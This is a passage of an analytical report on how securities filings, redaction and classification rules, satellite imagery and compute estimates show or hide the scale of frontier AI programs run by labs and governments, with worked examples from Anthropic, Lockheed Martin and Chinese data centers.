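Newhard points out that Castle Bravo took place before US courts restricted trading on inside information. An employee who bought a supplier's shares because of a lab's secret order would now risk prosecution. Analysts may still trade on what they work out from public evidence, such as satellite images of building sites.

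### Share prices around model releases

Economists have begun to run event studies on AI, mostly around public announcements. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures how closely each company's shares followed the growth of AI use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models. In the five-day windows around 29 releases by leading developers, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which is only weakly statistically significant.

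Part of the gain, perhaps half, came before the releases, since the difference reached about 3.5% when measured from five days beforehand. Traders may have heard about the models early, or labs may have given hints. However, the most exposed large company was AppLovin, which sells advertising software. These share prices may reflect how fast AI is spreading, but they do not show which lab is ahead.

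Björkegren examined 47 releases and found the effects on Nvidia and other large technology companies too noisy to support a conclusion. *OpenAI's technological announcements* (Chou, Chen and He) found that Taiwanese shares associated with AI outperformed those of similar companies after OpenAI's announcements. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at companies that AI agents might disrupt. The clearest reaction, around February 24, 2026, was spread across many of them.

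Investors can take days to react to a model even when it is public. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 model for anyone to download on January 20, 2025, but most of the fall in share prices came a week later. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this episode with the release of Kimi K3 by another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, on July 16, 2026.

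| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | not listed | −35.1% |

R1 was reportedly very cheap to train, which made investors doubt that labs would need so many chips. K3 cost customers about as much as other leading models, so it mainly threatened labs that sold similar models. Taboga warns that these are raw price changes. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating in July 2026.

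Government bond prices may be a better guide to overall AI progress than share prices, because the bonds' payments do not depend on any company's profits. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around the dates of 30 AI model releases. Long-term yields, the annual returns buyers can expect, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline seems to have begun before the releases, when some outside experts already had access to the models. But Björkegren found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone could download, and economists disagree about what either movement means.

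Bets on the secret itself are much easier to interpret than share prices. Björkegren notes that on one prediction market, where people bet on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5, the price began to move four days before the release. None of these studies tests whether prices move when a lab finishes training a model it has not announced. To test that, economists would need to know the dates when training finished, just as Dube and colleagues had dates for the coups.

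The falls at Z.ai and MiniMax suggest that the best equivalent of the lithium company is a listed lab with few other businesses. Anthropic has been such a lab since November 19, 2026, but two weeks of trading are too few to establish how its shares normally move. OpenAI is still private, though traders on cryptocurrency exchanges use contracts to bet on its future share price. The contracts fell 5% when Kimi K3 came out, but Taboga cautions that thin trading may limit what they reveal. Even with a longer trading record, a competitor who saw Anthropic's shares jump on a day without news would not know whether the cause was a better model or a large new customer.

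## Legal ways to withhold information from investors

Outsiders often have to guess why a lab's shares have moved, partly because the law lets the lab leave many details out of its filings. Companies mainly use this freedom to hide prices, products and customers from competitors. Other rules keep government secrets out of securities filings, and a government might hope to use them to hide an AI program inside a listed company. Those rules hide technical details quite well, but they are much less effective at hiding large sums of money.

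### Redactions, segments and unnamed customers

Companies can black out some terms of the contracts they attach to a registration statement, as Anthropic did. Until 2019 they had to ask the SEC for permission and justify each redaction. Now they can usually redact terms without permission, though the SEC's staff may ask to see the missing text. To keep other parts of a filing confidential, a company normally has to apply under Rule 24b-2. The rule (*Nondisclosure of information filed with the Commission and with any exchange*, in the Code of Federal Regulations) requires these applications on paper, even from companies that must file electronically.

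Companies can also disclose less by combining activities into one segment, a part of the business with its own published results. US accounting rules base segments on how senior managers review the business, and generally require separate figures for any segment with at least 10% of the company's revenue, profit or assets. A lab that only does research may not count as a segment, because a segment normally has to be able to earn revenue. Alphabet combines the cost of developing its general AI models with various corporate costs under "Alphabet-level activities", so its accounts do not show what DeepMind spends.

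Suppliers can also leave out a customer's name, though this did little to conceal that SpaceX's "Customer B" was Anthropic.

### What redaction costs

Investors may pay less for shares in a company that hides its contract terms. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) summarizes a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. About 40% had redacted at least one important contract, typically removing prices, technical specifications, deadlines or milestone payments. AI labs closely resemble the companies that redacted, which were younger than the others, spent more on research, faced more competition and were more likely to have venture capital backing.

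The economists measured the cost by underpricing, the gap between the price at which a company sells its shares and the price at the end of the first day of trading:

underpricing = (first closing price − offer price) ÷ offer price

High underpricing means the company could probably have charged more for its shares. Underpricing averaged about 21%. After the economists allowed for other known influences, it was about seven percentage points higher for companies that had redacted information. Those companies also took 13 days longer to go public.

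For Anthropic, which offered $81.3 billion of shares before its banks' extra purchases, seven percentage points would be

0.07 × $81.3 billion ≈ $5.7 billion

or more than half of its compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. This only indicates the scale of the possible cost. The study covers the internet boom of the late 1990s, when first-day gains were often enormous, and none of its companies raised anything close to what Anthropic did. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, less than the average in the study, despite its redactions.

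Redaction may not have caused the whole difference. A young company with an unproven product is hard to value even if it publishes every contract, and statistical controls may not fully capture this. But later share prices support the idea that investors were missing information. For three years after listing, the share prices of companies that had redacted moved more for company-specific reasons than those of companies that had not. By the fourth year this gap had disappeared, presumably because investors had seen enough results to judge the business.

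The same companies had higher profits and faster sales growth than others in their industries during those three years. Boone sees this as evidence that secrecy helped them compete, though companies with better products also have more to protect. Their managers seem to have expected a low share price at first. Insiders sold their shares more slowly, and the companies were more likely to raise more money later, when investors knew them better. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars immediately is less able to wait for a better price.

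### Classified information in securities filings

A company that works for a defense or intelligence agency may have information that it must not publish. Securities Act Rule 171, adopted in 1968, prohibits registration statements and prospectuses from containing information that a US agency has classified to protect national defense or foreign policy (*Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). Exchange Act Rule 0-6 applies the same ban to periodic reports and to the proxy statements that companies send shareholders before a vote (*Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, Code of Federal Regulations).

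These rules take the decision away from the company, which must show the material to the responsible agency before filing. If the company leaves something out, it must file a written statement from the agency that the information is classified or that the agency is still deciding whether it is. Filed documents are normally public, so such a statement could alert readers that something is missing.

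A lab cannot classify its own research. Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. They may not classify information to hide a violation of the law. A secret training method that Anthropic developed with its own money would ordinarily be a trade secret. If a government agency paid for the work, the agency could classify the method and perhaps the size of the contract.

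Rule 171 lets a company rely on the agency's statement when omitting information, but neither rule permits it to lie. Suppose a contractor knows that its classified program is two years late. It may have to stay silent about what it is building and why the program is late, but it cannot assure investors that all its major programs are on schedule. The law on half-truths still applies to whatever it publishes.

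### Relief from keeping accurate books

Another exemption extends to a company's internal records. Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to keep accurate books and to control how employees spend money. Section 13(b)(3), reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Periodical and other reports* (2020), exempts companies from these duties, and from liability under them, for certain acts done in cooperation with a federal agency responsible for national security. The agency's head must give a specific written directive describing the circumstances. The directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it, and the House and Senate intelligence committees receive a yearly summary.

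Congress passed this exemption in 1977 as part of a law against foreign bribery. An early draft, the SEC Historical Society's *Proposed Amendatory Language* (1977), explains that without an exemption, a company could break the new law by disguising a secret payment in its books to protect an intelligence operation. It also states that the exemption should not stop the SEC from investigating whether a company was misusing it. The draft covered only classified information, whereas the final law refers more broadly to matters concerning national security.

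Agency heads can issue directives exempting companies from some securities rules only under presidential authority. On May 5, 2006, President George W. Bush assigned his role in granting that authority to the Director of National Intelligence, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). William McLucas, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, warned that secrecy might lead some companies to "play fast and loose with their numbers". The headline of the article that quoted him, *Intelligence Czar Can Waive SEC Rules*, overstates the exemption, since companies must still file audited annual accounts and are still banned from defrauding investors.

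It is less clear whether the exemption protects a company that knowingly falsifies an entry. A separate paragraph of the U.S. Code, added in 1988, forbids this, and the exemption does not mention that paragraph. Even on the broadest reading of the exemption, a directive mainly helps a company conceal payments small enough to leave its published totals roughly correct. The public cannot tell how often agencies have issued directives, because the agencies do not publish the summaries they send to Congress.

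### Lockheed Martin's classified aircraft program

Defense contractors show how much these rules leave exposed. On July 22, 2025 Lockheed Martin (2025) announced a $950 million charge on a classified program in its Aeronautics division, which builds aircraft. It blamed problems with design, integration and testing. The charge was large because of the way accountants treat an unprofitable contract. Once a contractor expects its costs to exceed the price, it must record the whole expected loss at once:

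total loss recorded = expected cost of the contract − price of the contract

If the estimate later gets worse, the contractor records the increase. Years of future overspending can therefore appear in a single quarter.

FlightGlobal (2025) reported that Lockheed's chief executive, James Taiclet, confirmed to analysts that the company had a fixed-price development contract with the US government, and described the technology as "game changing" and "magical". He said classification prevented him from revealing how many years the contract would last, except that the number was "not unlimited". FlightGlobal could rule out the next Air Force and Navy fighters as the classified project, since Lockheed was no longer competing to build either.

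A year later, Lockheed Martin's quarterly report (2026) gave total losses on the program of about $1.8 billion, which means the company had recorded some $850 million before the July 2025 charge. The report listed the main causes, including weak software development, a new test plan, and design changes needed for safety after a "discrete event" that it did not describe. A foreign intelligence service could learn from this that the program was behind schedule and roughly which kinds of work had gone wrong, but not what the aircraft was for or how it worked.

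Lockheed could hardly have kept the charge quiet. Aeronautics reported an operating loss of $98 million for the quarter. Without the charge, it would have made a profit of

−$98 million + $950 million = $852 million

and investors would have demanded to know what had happened to it. The whole company still made a net profit of $342 million, although FlightGlobal described the quarter as an overall loss.

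The shares fell almost 11% that day, their steepest drop since October 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lockheed Investor Sues After Classified Program Profit Hit* (2025). With about 233 million shares outstanding, the company lost nearly $12 billion in market value, around seven times the charges it had announced. Investors may have feared further losses or trusted the managers' forecasts less. Helicopter programs for Canada and Turkey accounted for about 40% of the charges, so the fall can't be attributed to the classified program alone.

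On July 28, shareholders sued Lockheed for fraud, alleging that it had misled people who bought its shares between January 2024 and July 2025, partly about classified programs. Classification did not stop them from suing, but it could make their case harder to prove. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court left part of a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft undecided because a full hearing would have revealed military secrets. If the government raised a similar objection in a shareholder lawsuit, courts might be unable to decide even a valid claim.

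The type of contract also affects how much the public learns. Shareholders pay for cost overruns on a fixed-price contract, while the government pays for them on a cost-reimbursable one. Lockheed Martin describes the contractor's main financial risks under cost-reimbursable contracts as lower fees, lower profit rates or cancellation. The first phase of a classified program in Lockheed's missile division is cost-reimbursable, but the later phases have fixed prices at which the company expects to lose money, and it has recorded losses of about $1.5 billion. A government that wanted to keep trouble in a secret AI program out of a lab's accounts would do better to reimburse the lab's costs, so that any overruns would fall on the public budget.

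### Howard Hughes and the Glomar Explorer

The CIA once concealed a project with the help of a company that had no outside shareholders. In 1974 it used a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer to lift part of a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor. The ship was too large to hide, so the billionaire Howard Hughes let the CIA pretend that he had built it to mine manganese from the seabed. A CIA history of the project, partly declassified in 2010, gives several reasons for choosing him. Hughes was his company's only shareholder, he was rich enough to make the story believable, and he was already known for his secrecy.

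A listed mining company would have had to explain to investors why it was building such an expensive ship and what return it expected. Hughes had no outside investors, and the government was paying for the ship. Listed companies, including Lockheed, worked on the project as contractors, but they could treat it as one more job for a customer. The secret came out after a burglary at one of Hughes's Los Angeles offices. Officials feared that the thieves had taken a document about the project, and the *Los Angeles Times* published a first, partly inaccurate story in February 1975.

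When a journalist requested records about the CIA's efforts to suppress the story of its salvage ship, the Glomar Explorer, the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any. Lawyers still call this a Glomar response. A listed company cannot give its auditors such a response when they ask how it spent several billion dollars.

The project reportedly cost about $350 million, which is more than $2 billion in today's money. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every three weeks in the third quarter of 2026. Instead of a cover story for one ship, an AI lab would need one for a series of data centers, each with a power connection and thousands of construction workers.

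### State secrets in China

Under Chinese securities rules that took effect in July 2025, companies listed in mainland China must not disclose state secrets. In periodic reports, they may replace names with codes, summarize figures or remove key details. They may also postpone or omit disclosure of commercial secrets, including core technology that would help competitors if revealed. But if a commercial secret leaks or rumors about it spread, the company must disclose it promptly. The rules also forbid companies from using secrecy to evade their other duties.

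China and the United States probably differ most in what counts as a secret. Chinese law includes economic development, science and technology among the fields of state secrets, and Chinese officials have more freedom than American ones to apply the law to a company's own work. An American lab can usually decide whether to publish research it pays for itself, but a Chinese lab may not have that choice.

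Z.ai and MiniMax, the two Chinese labs with the most detailed public accounts, are listed in Hong Kong, which has its own disclosure law, but mainland rules still affect them. Since 2023, Chinese companies that list abroad or in Hong Kong have needed official approval before giving state secrets to banks, auditors or foreign regulators. Both labs nonetheless published how much they spent on compute for research and development, so the Chinese government evidently did not require those totals to be kept out of a prospectus as secrets.

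### Reports twice a year

The SEC has proposed letting listed companies of every kind, including AI labs, publish their results every six months instead of every quarter, which would delay disclosure. The agency required half-yearly reports from 1955 until it switched to quarterly ones in 1970. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that giving companies more options could make reporting less standardized.

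Much of the public response has been hostile. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) describes objections from the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, which expect the proposal to widen the gap between what insiders and investors know and to raise costs for advisers and their clients. Keep It Quarterly's campaign page, *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), counts more than 200,000 comments and cites a tracker at Ohio State University that found 99% opposed. People who dislike a proposal are much more likely to write in, especially when a campaign asks them to, so these figures don't measure general opinion. According to the campaign, the SEC's chairman thinks the letters reflect a misunderstanding and intends to go ahead.

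The SEC's semi-annual reporting rule was still a proposal on November 24, 2026, when *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Schrand, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the rule's benefits and understated its harms.

Reporting every six months instead of every three can hide how quickly a lab is growing. Anthropic's compute bill rose by nearly two thirds from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 77% from the second to the third. A half-yearly report would have concealed the first increase by giving only the total for January to June, about $9 billion. The second increase would have stayed hidden until the annual report, due by the end of March, which would have combined the third quarter with the fourth. Competitors would have learned of it almost five months later than they did.

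Half-yearly reporting would delay but not prevent the disclosure of a large program. The delay would be shorter if Anthropic's suppliers kept reporting every quarter. In October, SpaceX reported its revenue from Customer B before Anthropic had published any third-quarter accounts. Half-yearly reporting would therefore hide a lab's growth well only if its main partners also chose it.

### Whether a company could hide a frontier AI program

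Suppose a listed company wanted to spend $10 billion a year on an AI program without revealing that the program existed. That budget would rent 570,000–950,000 H100-equivalents all year at the prices Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave ($1.20–2 an hour each), or roughly half to four fifths of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total compute in December 2025. Some companies could hide such a program far more easily than others.

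| Company | Yearly spending | Share taken by a $10 billion program |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $200 billion of capex | 5% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion of capex | 6% |
| Meta | about $140 billion of capex | 7% |
| Anthropic | about $40 billion of compute, at the third-quarter rate | 25% |

Google could keep the program from investors without a national security exemption by buying the chips as part of its normal orders and recording the researchers' salaries as research and development. Its accounts would be correct but would not show what the chips were for. Late deliveries alone cut Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, so an outsider could easily mistake half of the program's cost for a change in the delivery schedule. Google would still have to avoid misleading investors about its AI work, and thousands of employees and suppliers would know about parts of the program.

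Anthropic could not hide a $10 billion program in the same way, but it could hide the program's purpose. Its accounts combine compute for training with compute for customers, so it might spend the money on an undisclosed model and still report the total honestly. It might have to disclose the model when it next sold shares.

Hiding the money itself is a different matter, because a company's accounts have to add up:

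cash at the end = cash at the start + money received − money spent

If Anthropic left $10 billion of spending out of its accounts, it would have to report $10 billion of cash it did not have, and its auditors check bank balances with the banks. It could instead claim it spent the money on something else, such as a building, but that would be a false statement to investors. Rules 171 and 0-6 let a company omit a classified fact, but not publish totals it knows are wrong. The exemption in Section 13(b)(3) covers only the books behind those totals.

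The SEC could in theory grant a wider exemption. Its general powers under the securities laws let it exempt a company from many requirements if doing so serves the public interest and is consistent with protecting investors. The government might meet the first condition by citing a military threat. The second would be very hard to meet if the exemption hid the largest expense of a lab whose shares millions of people hold.

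A secret government contract would not hide a project from investors either. If an agency hired Anthropic to build a model and reimbursed its costs, the payments would raise Anthropic's revenue and the work would raise its compute bill. Once the agency supplied 10% of revenue, Anthropic would have to disclose that it had a customer of that size, unless the agency classified that fact. To keep these sums out of Anthropic's accounts, the government could own the computers and pay for the power itself, with Anthropic supplying only engineers, but then the program would no longer depend on private investors.

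## What a rival government can and cannot learn from financial records

Google could hide a $10 billion AI program from someone who had only its accounts, but a rival government can also buy satellite images, search building permits, study customs statistics and pay people for information. Financial records make these other sources more useful by showing roughly how much computing power a country or company probably has, and often which suppliers, lenders and places to investigate first.

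### From a sum of money to a building

An analyst can start by turning money into electrical power. In its guide to how it tracks data centers, Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power that the servers and network use:

expected IT power = spending on AI data centers ÷ $38 billion per gigawatt

If a company has spent $7.6 billion on a new site, it should have about 200 megawatts of computers there. The computers give off heat, and most of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. If an analyst finds only two such towers at the new site, the company has probably finished only part of it or spent some of the money elsewhere.

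Such estimates are usually less exact. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It therefore compares several sources where it can. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

Each source has gaps. Permits can reveal the number of backup generators and planned buildings, but plans change. Customs statistics can show a jump in server imports from a particular country, but they usually don't show who bought the servers, and they miss smuggled ones. Human sources can explain what a building is for, which a satellite image may not show. According to TechNode (2026), people familiar with DeepSeek's plans said that the Chinese lab would install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia and use them to serve customers, not to train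 models.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much an outsider can learn about a Chinese data center without financial records. Satellite images showed workers clearing land for three zones in October 2023, but only two of them later had enough cooling for AI. Epoch AI judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because the fans on its cooling towers were blurred by movement. For another building, the evidence included parked cars. In September 2026 a local government announced that a further building had passed a completion step, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for the servers. It estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculated the cost from the site's power, so the cost isn't independent evidence of the site's size.

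China can study American labs more easily than the United States can study Chinese ones, because its analysts can start from the quarterly accounts of Microsoft, SpaceX or Anthropic, while Huawei and DeepSeek are not listed on any stock exchange. American analysts can partly make up for this with commercial data. *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the private intelligence firm Strider and the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, maps China's AI data centers using Strider's proprietary data. In the United States, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data centers based partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

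### Chips with an owner but no address

Financial records are much better at showing who owns AI chips than where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to study how governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI. It reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15%. Of the 4.5 million chips it had not traced to a specific company, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

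The 20.2 million are H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Suppliers had sold them by the end of 2025, but several million were probably not yet running. "Traced" means that Epoch AI divided these sales among buyers, not that anyone followed individual chips. Epoch AI counts chips that a lab rents as the cloud company's.

The 15% figure is out of date. It appears to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The same 2.5 million would be only 12% of 20.2 million. The figure also does not measure how much an outsider could find, because Epoch AI started with the largest American sites. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

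China's total is especially uncertain. The 1.12 million excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. If all of them were H100s, 100,000 would add 9% to the Chinese total. Nvidia's revenue would still include these chips, but Epoch AI would probably have assigned them to another owner. Chinese media reports suggest a higher total. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that cites them, wrote in May that Inner Mongolia had about 17% of the country's AI compute, roughly as much as SpaceX's Colossus 1. If Colossus 1 has 300,000 H100-equivalents, the national total is

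300,000 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 1.8 million

Growth since December, smuggled chips, older chips and exaggeration by local officials could all contribute to the difference.

### How large a hidden project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That is not very reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents is not much less than Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025. The limit also applies only to projects whose owner is unknown. If Google ran a secret project in its own data centers, the chips would count as traced.

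Smaller projects are harder to find by any method. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, which assumes about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, with Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate cost | Share of Google's yearly capex | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.8 billion | 1.9% | A large data center, difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | $380 million | 0.2% | Unusually large cooling equipment for the building's size |
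| 1,000 | $38 million | 0.02% | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | $3.8 million | 0.002% | A 12-meter container |

Satellites can therefore find projects that are far too small to stand out in a big company's accounts. But there is little evidence for the smallest size they can detect. It comes mainly from one computer program that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. This limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

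A project with 10,000 H100s could perform between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations in a year at the peak speed and utilization that Denain and Wu assumed for training runs. That is at least as many as OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4o. A lab also needs compute for experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research budget in 2024, so a hidden project of this size would be better suited to copying known methods than to finding new ones.

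Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties expect fairly little from public information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main methods. Three use security features in chips or devices attached to them, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The paper lists satellite images and open-source information as "less robust" supplements. Intelligence agencies can work without the other country's permission, but their effectiveness is unclear and third parties would struggle to check their findings.

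Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI treaties. Six would use satellites to look for hidden data centers, and only two include financial intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten classify financial intelligence as a way to track newly made chips, which seems right because payments can reveal chip purchases but show little about how the chips are used afterwards. However, an agency that can read bank transfers and private contracts could learn much more than one that relies on published accounts.

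### False alarm and false reassurance

An analyst who mistakes promised spending for actual spending will usually raise a false alarm, even if the figures are accurate. Anthropic's October filing listed $542–567 billion of compute commitments by Forlini's count, which is one of several. At its second-quarter spending rate of $5.6 billion, Anthropic would need about 25 years to spend that much, and some of the contracts last 20 years. In Inner Mongolia, projects already operating accounted for 7.46% of planned investment in computing, according to Trivium China. Huawei's site at Horinger may eventually have 50 buildings, according to one unconfirmed report, but Epoch AI found only three AI buildings running there in August 2026.

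A government also tends to be falsely alarmed when it mistakes compute used to serve customers for compute used for research. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI, so an analyst who assigned all of it to research would have overestimated research compute by a factor of about two. Higher compute prices can also be mistaken for more research. Anthropic's compute bill rose 77% in the third quarter of 2026, which a government might have attributed to a huge training run. But the company attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, according to Sacra, a firm that collects data on private companies. A government can be falsely reassured if it assumes that chips meant for serving customers won't be used for research. DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on its 160,000 Huawei chips, but it could decide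 to do so after installing them.

Compute is a poor measure of capability when training methods are improving. A simple model is

effective compute = computing power × efficiency of the methods

A lab with a fifth of its rival's computing power but methods three times as efficient would have 60% of the rival's effective compute. An analyst who looked only at chips would be falsely reassured. Many were before DeepSeek's 2025 release, even though the company had published papers on its methods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. That is good evidence that China will be short of chips, but weaker evidence that its models will stay behind.

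The same mistake can cause a false alarm when a rival's chips are hard to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. A Chinese lab may therefore get less work out of its chips than their rated speed suggests.

Old data usually causes false reassurance because AI compute is growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the world's largest single data center has doubled about every seven months. In a year it would grow by a factor of

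2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

so an analyst with last year's figure would think the largest site was less than a third of its real size. For a particular site or lab, old data can instead cause false alarm. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of a data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, so earlier plans would have made it look closer to completion than it was. SpaceX's AI lab had Colossus 1 to itself in 2025 but has since rented it to Anthropic.

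A rival government that believes exaggerated claims will be alarmed without reason. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claimed that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* tests this and other claims against technical papers and supply-chain data. A careful intelligence service would do the same, because a company may exaggerate to attract investors or to please officials who want China to stop depending on Nvidia. But an analyst who dismissed every ambitious claim would also make mistakes, since most of the leaked revenue forecasts from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 turned out to be too low.

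### How much a doubling of spending should change minds

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a rival country's leading lab has doubled its spending in a year. The agency had thought there was a 5% chance that the lab was near a breakthrough. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs, gives the new probability:

P(near | report) = P(report | near) × P(near) ÷ [P(report | near) × P(near) + P(report | not near) × P(not near)]

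Here P(report | near) is the chance of seeing such a report if the lab is near a breakthrough. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the chance is 90% if the lab is near a breakthrough and 60% if it isn't, because a successful AI company often doubles its spending just to serve more customers. The new probability is

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

The agency should be only slightly more worried, and other evidence would matter more. If ordinary growth were as likely as a breakthrough to produce the report, the probability of a breakthrough would stay at 5%, however large the sum.

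| What the agency learns | Chance if the lab is near a breakthrough | Chance if it is not | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial lab doubled its spending | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| It did not double its spending | 10% | 40% | 1% |
| It doubled its spending while revenue stayed flat | 30% | 5% | 24% |
| A state lab with no customers doubled its spending | 90% | 5% | 49% |

Revenue is one of the most useful figures for a rival government because it helps explain a lab's spending, although it is not direct evidence about research. If revenue rises along with spending, a likely explanation is that the lab is spending more to serve customers. If revenue doesn't rise, the government should look for another explanation, which might still be harmless, such as higher chip prices or a failed product.

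The agency must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The first report multiplied the odds of a breakthrough by 1.5 (90% ÷ 60%). The lab's filing, a supplier's accounts and a newspaper article may all describe the same contract. If an analyst treated them as three independent reports, she would multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, and put the probability of a breakthrough at 15% instead of 7%.

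### Whether visible spending deters or provokes

A government may be less tempted to rush secretly toward a powerful AI system if it expects rivals to notice in time to respond. Visible spending makes surprise harder, and large data centers take time to build. Among the sites in Epoch AI's 2025 database, reaching one gigawatt of power took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. A rival that followed the contracts and construction would have time to expand its own program, tighten export controls or open negotiations. Visibility could also make restraint easier. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their AI development if they can't trust others to do the same.

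The opposing view is that visible spending looks like a race to a rival government. Mowshowitz puts the compute commitments in Anthropic's October filing at roughly $800 billion and thinks the company's core business plan is to have AI improve itself. A foreign government that saw both could conclude that it had to catch up before the gap became permanent. Its own spending would then alarm the United States, even if both sides had started with commercial aims.

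The Cold War offers evidence for both views, since better information reassured the Americans, who were ahead, and may have provoked the Soviets, who were behind. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Satellite photographs helped end that fear, and in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. The next month a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American superiority. Some historians think that this exposure of Soviet weakness helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba.

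Financial records differ from those photographs because data centers, unlike missiles, have many peaceful uses. Spending is more likely to reassure a rival if the rival can also see the customers who pay for it. A listed lab publishes its revenue alongside its costs, so a foreign government can check whether ordinary demand explains the growth. Discovering a large secret program with no customers would give that government much better reason to fear a race.

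## Whether private capital can finance secret AI development

A secret AI program with no customers needs outside funding. Private investors have the money, but they want to know what they are buying, and whatever a lab tells them may reach its rivals. Economists have studied this trade-off since around 1980. Their models help to show when a lab would rather disclose its progress than keep it secret, and how much it can raise in either case.

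### Why investors distrust silence

Suppose a seller knows how many apples are in each of his closed boxes, which can hold up to 100. He can't lie about the number, because buyers can count the apples later, but he doesn't have to disclose it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses this example to explain why he will disclose it anyway. If he says only that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best by disclosing the true number, even if he is the only seller in the market.

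*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misstate them. The buyer's best strategy is to assume that anything he withholds is very bad news, so he tells her everything. Both arguments are about customers, but they also apply to investors, who pay for something whose quality the seller knows better than they do. By this logic, if a lab refuses to discuss its unreleased models, investors should assume it has no good ones.

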